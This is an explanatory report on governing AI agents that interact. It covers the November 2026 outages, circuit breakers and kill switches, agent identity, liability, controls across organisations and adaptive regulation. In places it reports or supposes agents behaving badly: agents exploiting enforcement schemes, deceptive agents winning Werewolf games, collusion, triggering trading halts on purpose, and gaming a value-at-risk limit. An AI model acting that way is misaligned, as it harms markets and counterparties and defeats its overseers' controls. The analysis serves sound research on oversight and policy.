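The steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted less than five minutes, and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is more than 800 times as long. Such reports can help people prevent the next cascade, but only an automatic system or an operator who is already watching can stop one in progress.

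### Seven outages in a week

Several technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 tested how well anyone could explain problems that spanned many organisations. The main accounts are the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). They differ by a day on when the Microsoft outage began.

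| November | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A hidden defect, a surge of traffic and missing capacity |
| 13 | The FAA's air traffic network | Two sites flooded the network with data |
| 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 | United Airlines' systems | None given in either account |
| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
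| 17 | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

The FAA failure did the most visible damage. In El Dorado, Arkansas, a router began broadcasting data across the network while a contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fibre. A similar fault appeared in Amarillo, Texas, where engineers had done the same kind of work weeks earlier. Instability spread to 17 of the country's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop. Silverman reports that engineers had done similar work thousands of times without trouble, and that the FAA then switched off the broadcasting function on 69 routers.

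Microsoft's failure occurred only when several conditions coincided. A fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July contained a defect. In November, traffic surged while nearly 14% of capacity was offline for an unrelated reason, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. Microsoft could publish this explanation within days because it owned all the relevant records.

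Hanson points out that each organisation explained its own failure and that no federal agency published an account examining all seven together. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or an attack. Security officials told a House committee on 18 November that routine maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Microsoft said neither AI tools nor agents had caused its outage.

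### The indirect link to AI

AI may still have contributed through people's reactions to it. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and an alert in October urged organisations to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching. Senator Mark Warner likewise blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI exposes faster than systems can absorb the fixes.

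The evidence supports this explanation for the NSA but not for the whole cluster. Microsoft's defect dates from July, before the PHP alert, and the FAA was replacing copper because its telecoms provider required it. Microsoft has not disclosed the purpose of its July fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether an AI-discovered flaw prompted it too. A shared link to "maintenance and patching" is also weak evidence that the outages are connected, because so many outages follow some change.

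Even if hurried patching caused several of the outages, they would be emergent only if the organisations affected one another, for instance if one company's outage delayed repairs at another.

The cluster could also be a coincidence. Suppose every organisation prominent enough to make national news has a serious outage on average once every two years, independently of the others. With 50 such organisations, the chance of seven or more outages in a given week is below one in a million. With 500, it is about one in five. Nobody has published a reliable count of these organisations. Journalists also probably report small outages more readily after a few big ones.

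### What would have settled the question

An investigator would need a record of when and why each organisation made its recent changes, including the changes that caused no trouble. Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations that installed the PHP corrections had an outage that week, and so did 10 of 1,000 similar organisations that had not yet installed them. Patching would then account for roughly half of the 20 outages. The investigator could not make this comparison from the seven failures alone, because they include neither the successful patches nor the organisations that waited.

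The investigator would also need to know which organisations shared suppliers or software, and the exact order in which their systems failed. If a failure at one company came just before an unusual load at another, that would suggest the first may have led to the second. Ordinary outage records from earlier months would show how unusual the week was.

AI reporting laws would supply none of this. If a model finds a flaw and a person's faulty repair causes an outage, even a serious one, the model has not caused a critical safety incident. An outage that did not involve AI would not qualify either, so the records needed for comparison would be missing.

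The United States once had a body that might have asked for the data, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its first members took their seats in 2022, and it could examine incidents based on the harm they did, whether or not there was an attacker. The administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Even before then, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accident.

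Two proposals would create a successor. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board that could compel evidence. On 17 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers also want closer coordination between technology providers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. The need for such a board may last longer, since Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old systems as AI keeps finding flaws.

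### The case against watching more

The most serious objection to wider monitoring is privacy. A personal agent's log can contain its user's emails, purchases, medical questions and political plans. A government that collected such logs to detect cascades, or a later government that inherited them, could also use them to track its critics. The Consolidated Audit Trail drew the same objection on a smaller scale. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send it the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, which made the record less intrusive but made identifying the person behind a trade slower.

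Companies also have legitimate secrets. An agent's instructions may contain a trading strategy or a negotiating position, and a firm that had to share them might lose business to a rival. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted versions for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation without giving it to competitors, but the rule does not cover agents' logs.

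Wider monitoring is expensive as well. The audit trail costs on the order of $200 million a year, and it covers only one kind of activity, recorded in a standard format. Records from agents that write emails, run code and book tables would be larger and harder to combine. The November outages are a reason to start with something cheaper, such as a common format for recording changes and failures at the most important organisations.

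A central record would also be a target, because it would show an attacker which organisations depend on the same software and where one fault would spread furthest. Governments could not guarantee its safety. In the same month as the outages, someone breached an unclassified CIA system, according to a person who spoke to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

Several designs partly meet these objections. Companies can keep their own logs for a fixed period and release them only to an investigator after a serious event, as airlines do with flight recorders. This avoids a central store but gives no warning. For warnings, companies can combine encrypted totals, as in Kohli's method for measuring correlated trades, or publish only groups of conversations that include many users, as Anthropic does in its usage research. These methods protect individuals well, but someone has to choose the questions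 in advance. An unexpected pattern across several companies would probably stay hidden until it did enough damage for investigators to request the full logs.

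## Governing a system that cannot be fully seen

Everyday examples suggest that people can govern a system without seeing all of it. A thermostat keeps a house warm by measuring only the temperature, and a speed limit makes roads safer although the police never see most of the cars. After the United States repealed its national speed limit in 1995, many states raised theirs. Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter estimated in 2009 that the higher limits led to about 12,500 extra deaths over the following decade.

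Such rules work only while the chosen variable tracks the danger. A thermostat beside a fireplace turns the heating off while the bedrooms are still cold. Banks have a similar problem with "value at risk", the loss a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Brunnermeier points out that this figure does not measure how large the rarer losses are. Suppose a strategy loses $1 million on one day in 200 and earns $10,000 on all the others. It makes $4,950 a day on average (0.995 × 10,000 − 0.005 × 1,000,000), and its value at risk shows no loss. An AI agent told to maximise profit within a value-at-risk limit could find this strategy without intending to deceive.

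Anyone judging a proposal to govern AI agents therefore needs to know which variable the proposal acts on and how easily agents could change that variable without reducing the danger.

### Halting rules

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity once some quantity passes a threshold. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks whether markets need a similar mechanism for AI that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown. She does not yet propose one. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of AI agents lead to herding, and she suggests such work could also test possible safeguards.

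Stock exchanges have used market-wide circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the first threshold on four days in March 2020. The index closed down more than 7% on three of those days, but the fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

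China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Both times, prices fell the last two percentage points within minutes of reopening. The regulator then suspended the scheme.

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and three colleagues, derives it in a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold. The gap between thresholds probably matters as well. China left two percentage points between the first pause and closure, while the United States leaves 13.

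Pausing trading in individual shares can distort the prices of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed 1,278 automatic pauses on 471 shares and funds. Some traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do so reliably while many of those shares were paused. Some funds fell much further than their holdings.

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening, but he doubts they would work as well against AI traders. An agent could trigger a halt deliberately to keep a rival from trading, or take a position beforehand to profit when trading reopens. A simpler problem is that a fifteen-minute pause gives frightened people time to calm down but does not fix a faulty model.

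A kill switch turns off the agents themselves, and a single firm has good reason to want one. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

Switching off every AI trader in a market would be far more dangerous. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures to offset the risk. If the switch stops the agent between the two trades, its owner is left with the full risk of the shares. Lenders may then demand cash, forcing the owner to sell. Trading programs also supply most of the standing orders that others trade against, so few buyers would remain. Brunnermeier therefore calls the kill switch partly an illusion, since a market that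 depends on AI traders may be unable to function without them.

Random thresholds might help with the magnet effect. Brunnermeier recommends that central banks facing AI traders use genuine randomness within announced bounds. An exchange could do the same by secretly drawing each day's threshold from between 6% and 8%. Traders would still have a reason to sell early, but they could not aim at an exact price. This would need testing, since the uncertainty might also frighten traders into leaving sooner.

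### Limits on coupling and sameness

A safer design might prevent trouble from reaching the whole market. Brunnermeier proposes separate venues, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, officials could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. He compares this to watertight compartments in a ship. The slow venue would also keep people in practice at trading without AI.

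The main difficulty with separating human and AI venues is that arbitrageurs would carry selling from one to the other whenever prices differed. In the flash crash of 2010, selling began in the futures market, and arbitrageurs carried it into shares within minutes. Separation therefore protects the human venue only if a delay or a limit slows this trading, and then the same share can have two prices. In normal times, each venue would also have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market. An exchange would also struggle to tell whether a person who places an order is simply following an AI agent's advice.

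The same choice arises outside finance. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents by whether anyone designed them and how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. They expect the current course to produce a vast, unplanned agent economy with a very permeable boundary.

A completely sealed economy could collapse without hurting anyone outside it, but its agents could not buy anything for people outside it either. Spending limits are a compromise, though a limit on each agent does little to limit the total. If a platform lets each agent spend $200 a day, a million agents with the same fault can still spend $200 million in a day.

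Separate venues also help little if their agents run on the same model. Brunnermeier suggests requiring a variety of trading architectures, mainly to make collusion harder. He relies on the European Central Bank study in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models did. That study supports mixing different kinds of AI, but mixing suppliers may not be enough. In Kohli's simulation, replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones had no effect on the worst sell-offs, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors.

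A regulator could instead limit how closely agents' decisions coincide, which it can estimate from encrypted totals. Any such limit involves a tradeoff. Suppose the best model is wrong 5% of the time and the next best 8%. Requiring half of all firms to use the second would raise the average error rate from 5% to 6.5%, but fewer errors would affect everyone at once.

Exchanges can also make collusion less profitable by making retaliation harder. In the earlier example, a seller gains 5 by undercutting a rival and then loses 8 in the price war that follows. If the rival notices only half the time, the expected loss is 4 and undercutting pays. Brunnermeier suggests filling orders in batches at random times and publishing less detail about trades. Honest traders and outside researchers would also see less, however. He also suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that firms whose results look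 collusive would have to defend them. That would help a regulator who cannot interpret the programs, but it could punish a firm whose prices are high for an innocent reason.

### Identifiers and liability

Many of these rules assume that someone can tell agents apart and find their owners. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly one for every 88 agents. This matters wherever the number of agents counts as evidence. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers many identities, which then recommend each other until they look like an established business with satisfied customers. If each identity could be traced to a verified person or company, a reputation system could count all those recommendations as one.

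Technical standards for such identifiers exist, but according to Reid and colleagues, there is no issuer that everyone trusts. The organisation Let's Encrypt largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, but nobody has done the same for agents. Cancelling an identity is also hard, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Identities that expire quickly avoid this problem, but they are poorly suited to agents that run for months.

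A compulsory identifier would raise the same privacy concerns as a central store of logs, since it could link everything a person's agents do. One compromise is a credential that proves a real person is responsible for an agent but reveals that person's name only to a court. This would still not cover people who run agents on their own machines and decline to register them. Registered agents could refuse to deal with unregistered ones, but this would be practical only if enough agents were registered.

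Liability could encourage care even where no regulator is watching, because owners and developers would expect to pay for the harm they cause. Roden (2026), in *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?*, reports a Harvard Law School lecturer's view that existing law has a framework for this, by analogy with the law on dogs. Under common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes no matter how careful the keeper was, while a pet's owner is generally liable only if they had reason to know it was dangerous. By that analogy, courts could treat an agent with a record of hacking like a wild animal and an ordinary booking assistant like a pet.

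The analogy works less well for emergent harm, because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. An article from the Institute for Law & AI examines that question at three stages of an American lawsuit: whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether they breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. For personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, it recommends clear rules in the injured person's favour at the first stage, where courts now often examine the details of each case. This would stop a developer from avoiding liability at that stage by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact behaviour. Courts would still examine the details at the other two stages, which would keep liability limited. Those stages would remain difficult if the harm arose from interactions between several agents.

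Liability is weakest when many people each contribute a little. Suppose 10,000 AI assistants book tables their users never take, and a town's restaurants lose $1 million. Each user's share is $100, less than the cost of a lawsuit, and each can truthfully say that their own assistant would have done almost no harm alone. A deposit works better because the restaurants can charge it without proving who caused which losses.

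Another option is to require a person to approve important actions, so that a court has somebody to hold responsible. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on human approval for every action. An agent that acts once a second takes 28,800 actions in eight hours, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each can check 480. Requiring approval only above a certain sum is more practical, but Brunnermeier points out that, at any threshold, people stop looking if they have to approve too much, and approve blindly if they cannot understand what the agent is doing. A court can then hold the reviewer responsible, but the approval has not given anyone more control over the agent.

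### Controls across organisations

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who is able to carry them out in each of their three situations, which they call tiers.

| Tier | Who can act | Examples of controls | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Narrow permissions; tests of the agents together | Methods for testing interactions over long periods |
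| Several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation, and the platform | Joint tests; shared incident reports; cooling-off periods | Compatible standards; a shared place to test |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents; standards bodies for the rest | Treating every unknown agent as hostile; caps on spending and activity | Trusted identities; halts across platforms; monitoring of whole populations |

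One of their examples shows why the tier matters. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, and the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. The manager then notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. If both agents belonged to the same company, someone could cancel the deal, but an outside supplier may already have shipped the goods. The platform can reduce this danger by making agents confirm their authority just before they commit, or by delaying every deal for a few hours so that either side can withdraw. The delay also holds up deals that have nothing wrong with them, but it catches mistakes that nobody anticipated.

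On the open internet, nobody can impose such a delay on everyone. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat strangers as hostile. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceptive role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent people. General distrust makes agents safer but also prevents many honest deals.

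Halting a failure that spreads across platforms is harder still. Operators know how to stop trading on one exchange or withdraw a corrupted tool from one directory, but no standards body has organized them to do so jointly. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have after interrupting other companies' business. Reid and colleagues argue that arrangements for joint action are easier to build now than after agents depend on incompatible systems. But standards written before anyone knows which failures are common could commit operators to the wrong measures.

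The tiers are useful for finding gaps in responsibility, but less useful for assessing how well the controls work, because Reid and colleagues present the controls as options that could in principle help and leave each organisation to judge their cost.

### Norms among agents

Where no authority covers everyone, agents might restrain one another. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear over the radio that whales are ahead. Ninety turn back. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. Well-behaved AI agents could lose out to badly behaved ones in the same way. Bariach and Law conclude that the conditions under which agents interact deserve as much investment as the behaviour of each agent.

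Fishing communities have solved similar problems without a central authority. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes roughly a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for named fishing spots every September and then moved along by one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places. Fishers would notice anyone who had taken their spot for the day, so enforcement took little effort and nobody had to watch the whole fishery.

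The fishers of Alanya knew one another and expected to meet again, but agents often don't. A penalty deters someone who cares only about profit if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. If breaking a rule earns $10 and others notice one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $50. But an agent whose owner can buy a new identity for $1 loses only $1 when others ban the old one. Norms among agents therefore depend heavily on reliable identifiers.

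Agents can misuse enforcement schemes against each other. In simulations with competing language-model agents, misaligned agents exploited simple schemes to gain an advantage, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do so. Schemes were harder to exploit when they raised the penalty for repeated offences and estimated each agent's reliability over time, so that a false accusation from an agent with a poor record carried less weight.

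Somebody also has to decide which norms to enforce. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He prefers the arrangement in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. He judges governance by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it. This matters in practice because, in naming-game experiments he helped run, populations of agents settled on conventions that none of them had chosen. A bad convention could therefore take hold without anybody breaking a rule.

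### Rules that change

Risk-based AI laws sort systems into categories and set stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that this approach assumes stable boundaries between systems and a predictable path from cause to effect. Paz also expects companies to adapt to the categories. In a hypothetical example, a regulator imposes strict requirements on AI systems that make decisions such as hiring. Firms respond by dividing the decision among several programs and a human reviewer, none of which is high-risk by itself. Each part then passes its audit, even though the process as a whole still discriminates.

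A hiring process can show signs of discrimination even if none of its stages does so separately. American regulators generally treat it as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a hiring process has four stages, and the ratio at each stage is 85%. An auditor who examines the stages separately finds nothing wrong, but the ratio over the whole process is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

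Paz offers no data on how often firms respond like this. His scenario suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, measuring the result of the whole process as well as its parts, which risk-based law can require. His criticism is stronger when the parts belong to different companies and react to one another, because then no single company can supply the overall result. He proposes that regulators treat each rule as an intervention, simulate its effects beforehand, monitor them and revise the rule.

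In *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (2025), Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen draw on public health and climate policy to recommend early interventions that can be expanded, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that prompt a response in time. Timing matters most when a danger grows exponentially. If it doubles every three months and a regulator needs a year to respond, it will be sixteen times as large when the response begins. The regulator would have to start preparing its response at one-sixteenth of the level it wants to prevent, when the problem still looks minor.

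Acting early will produce false alarms. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it has become hard to change. Rules that change often also make investment riskier, and an agency that can rewrite its own rules holds a lot of power.

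Brunnermeier prefers blunt rules for a related reason. A finely tuned rule gives AI agents more details to exploit, and drafting it takes knowledge of the agents that the regulator lacks. He admits that blunt rules restrict harmless risks along with harmful ones. But regulators can still revise a blunt rule. During the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, short of the 10% that could have triggered a market-wide halt. Because they had seen the rule fail, American regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7% and based it on the broader S&P 500. Traders knew exactly what the rule was before and after the change. It still took almost three years for the new thresholds to take effect, which would be slow for a population of agents that can change in a day.

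### Resilience

Some measures, such as faster recovery, help no matter what has gone wrong, so they require the least observation. A service's total downtime is the number of failures multiplied by their average length. A payment system that fails once a year for ten hours is down five times as long as one that fails twice for an hour each time. Speeding up recovery can therefore reduce downtime more than preventing half of the failures.

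Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, and cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022 as a model. She also asks whether the most important firms should keep entirely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main systems from nothing. Cyberattacks are her immediate concern, but the same preparations would help after a failure caused by interacting agents.

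Backups decay if nobody uses them, and Brunnermeier gives cash as an example. When a blackout struck Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked, but a society that rarely uses cash stops maintaining the machines and transport that cash depends on. He wants central banks to run stress tests that assume a widely used AI model has failed or suddenly disappeared, which does not require anyone to predict why. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an older version and keep essential services running.

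Financial buffers work on the same principle. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 5% of their value. With capital of 10, it can survive a 10% loss, whether the cause was AI agents all selling at once or a war. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, who advise the European Systemic Risk Board, suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers, updating the rules on market abuse and adapting central banks' lending facilities. They also want AI's providers and users to bear part of the risk.

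A mixture of measures makes sense because they fail in different ways. A trading halt can stop a faulty program, which capital cannot do, but it does not replace lost capital. The measures can interfere with each other, though. If a halt in the stock market prevents a fund from selling shares to meet its obligations, the fund may sell bonds instead and spread the trouble to a market that was calm. Regulators would need to test the policies together, much as developers need to test agents together.

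Resilience also has limits. Backups and buffers cost money every year, even in the many years when nobody needs them, and traders who expect a rescue may take more risk. Resilience can help a payment system recover from a bad day, but it helps little when the harm is irreversible, as with deaths in a nuclear strike.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that most of these proposals respond to dangers that will arrive slowly enough for existing institutions to handle. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. The history of electricity supports them. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took decades to gain much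 from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and work organised around steam power.

Evidence from 2026 also supports them. Breeden says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Reid and colleagues interviewed people in insurance, finance and online retail, and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose and tightly restricted those that deal with the public. A company worried about its reputation already has a reason to be careful, even without a new theory of complexity.

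The argument is weaker for personal agents. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can use an agent without a compliance department's approval, and millions of people set up Meta's Muse within weeks. Gradual adoption can also have sudden effects. In the earlier example of two exchanges, adding a few agents can turn shrinking imbalances into growing ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They therefore share more with the advocates of complexity than one would expect from the dispute. For example, both sides can support a tested backup for payments, whether they expect slow change or fear a cascade.

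Sceptics also worry that "complexity" can excuse almost anything. A company can say that nobody could have foreseen the harm and that nobody is to blame, while a government can say that it has to monitor every interaction because any of them might start a cascade. Paz says that complexity demands better policy, not paralysis, but his argument leaves room for both excuses. He writes that no individual decision caused the failure in his hiring scenario, which a company could quote to avoid blame. He also wants institutions to have the authority to adapt rules as they learn, but does not say where that authority should end. Brunnermeier goes further by suggesting that, ideally, no AI model should reach the public until its supervisor has a more capable one. Governments would then have to lead the field permanently or hold everyone else back, and either would give them enormous power.

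Claims about complexity can also become impossible to refute. Supporters of a new rule can say it worked if harm falls, or that the system adapted and needs more rules if harm rises elsewhere. Regulators can guard against this by stating beforehand which harm should fall, by how much and by when, and by letting the rule expire if that does not happen. Sometimes they can run an experiment. In 2005 the SEC suspended a restriction on short selling (a way of betting that a price will fall) for the shares of about a third of the 3,000 largest American companies. It compared these shares with the rest and abolished the restriction two years later. An exchange could test a limit on AI trading in the same way. The comparison would miss any effect that spread from the test shares to the others, so a rule meant to stop cascades would also need tests in simulated markets.
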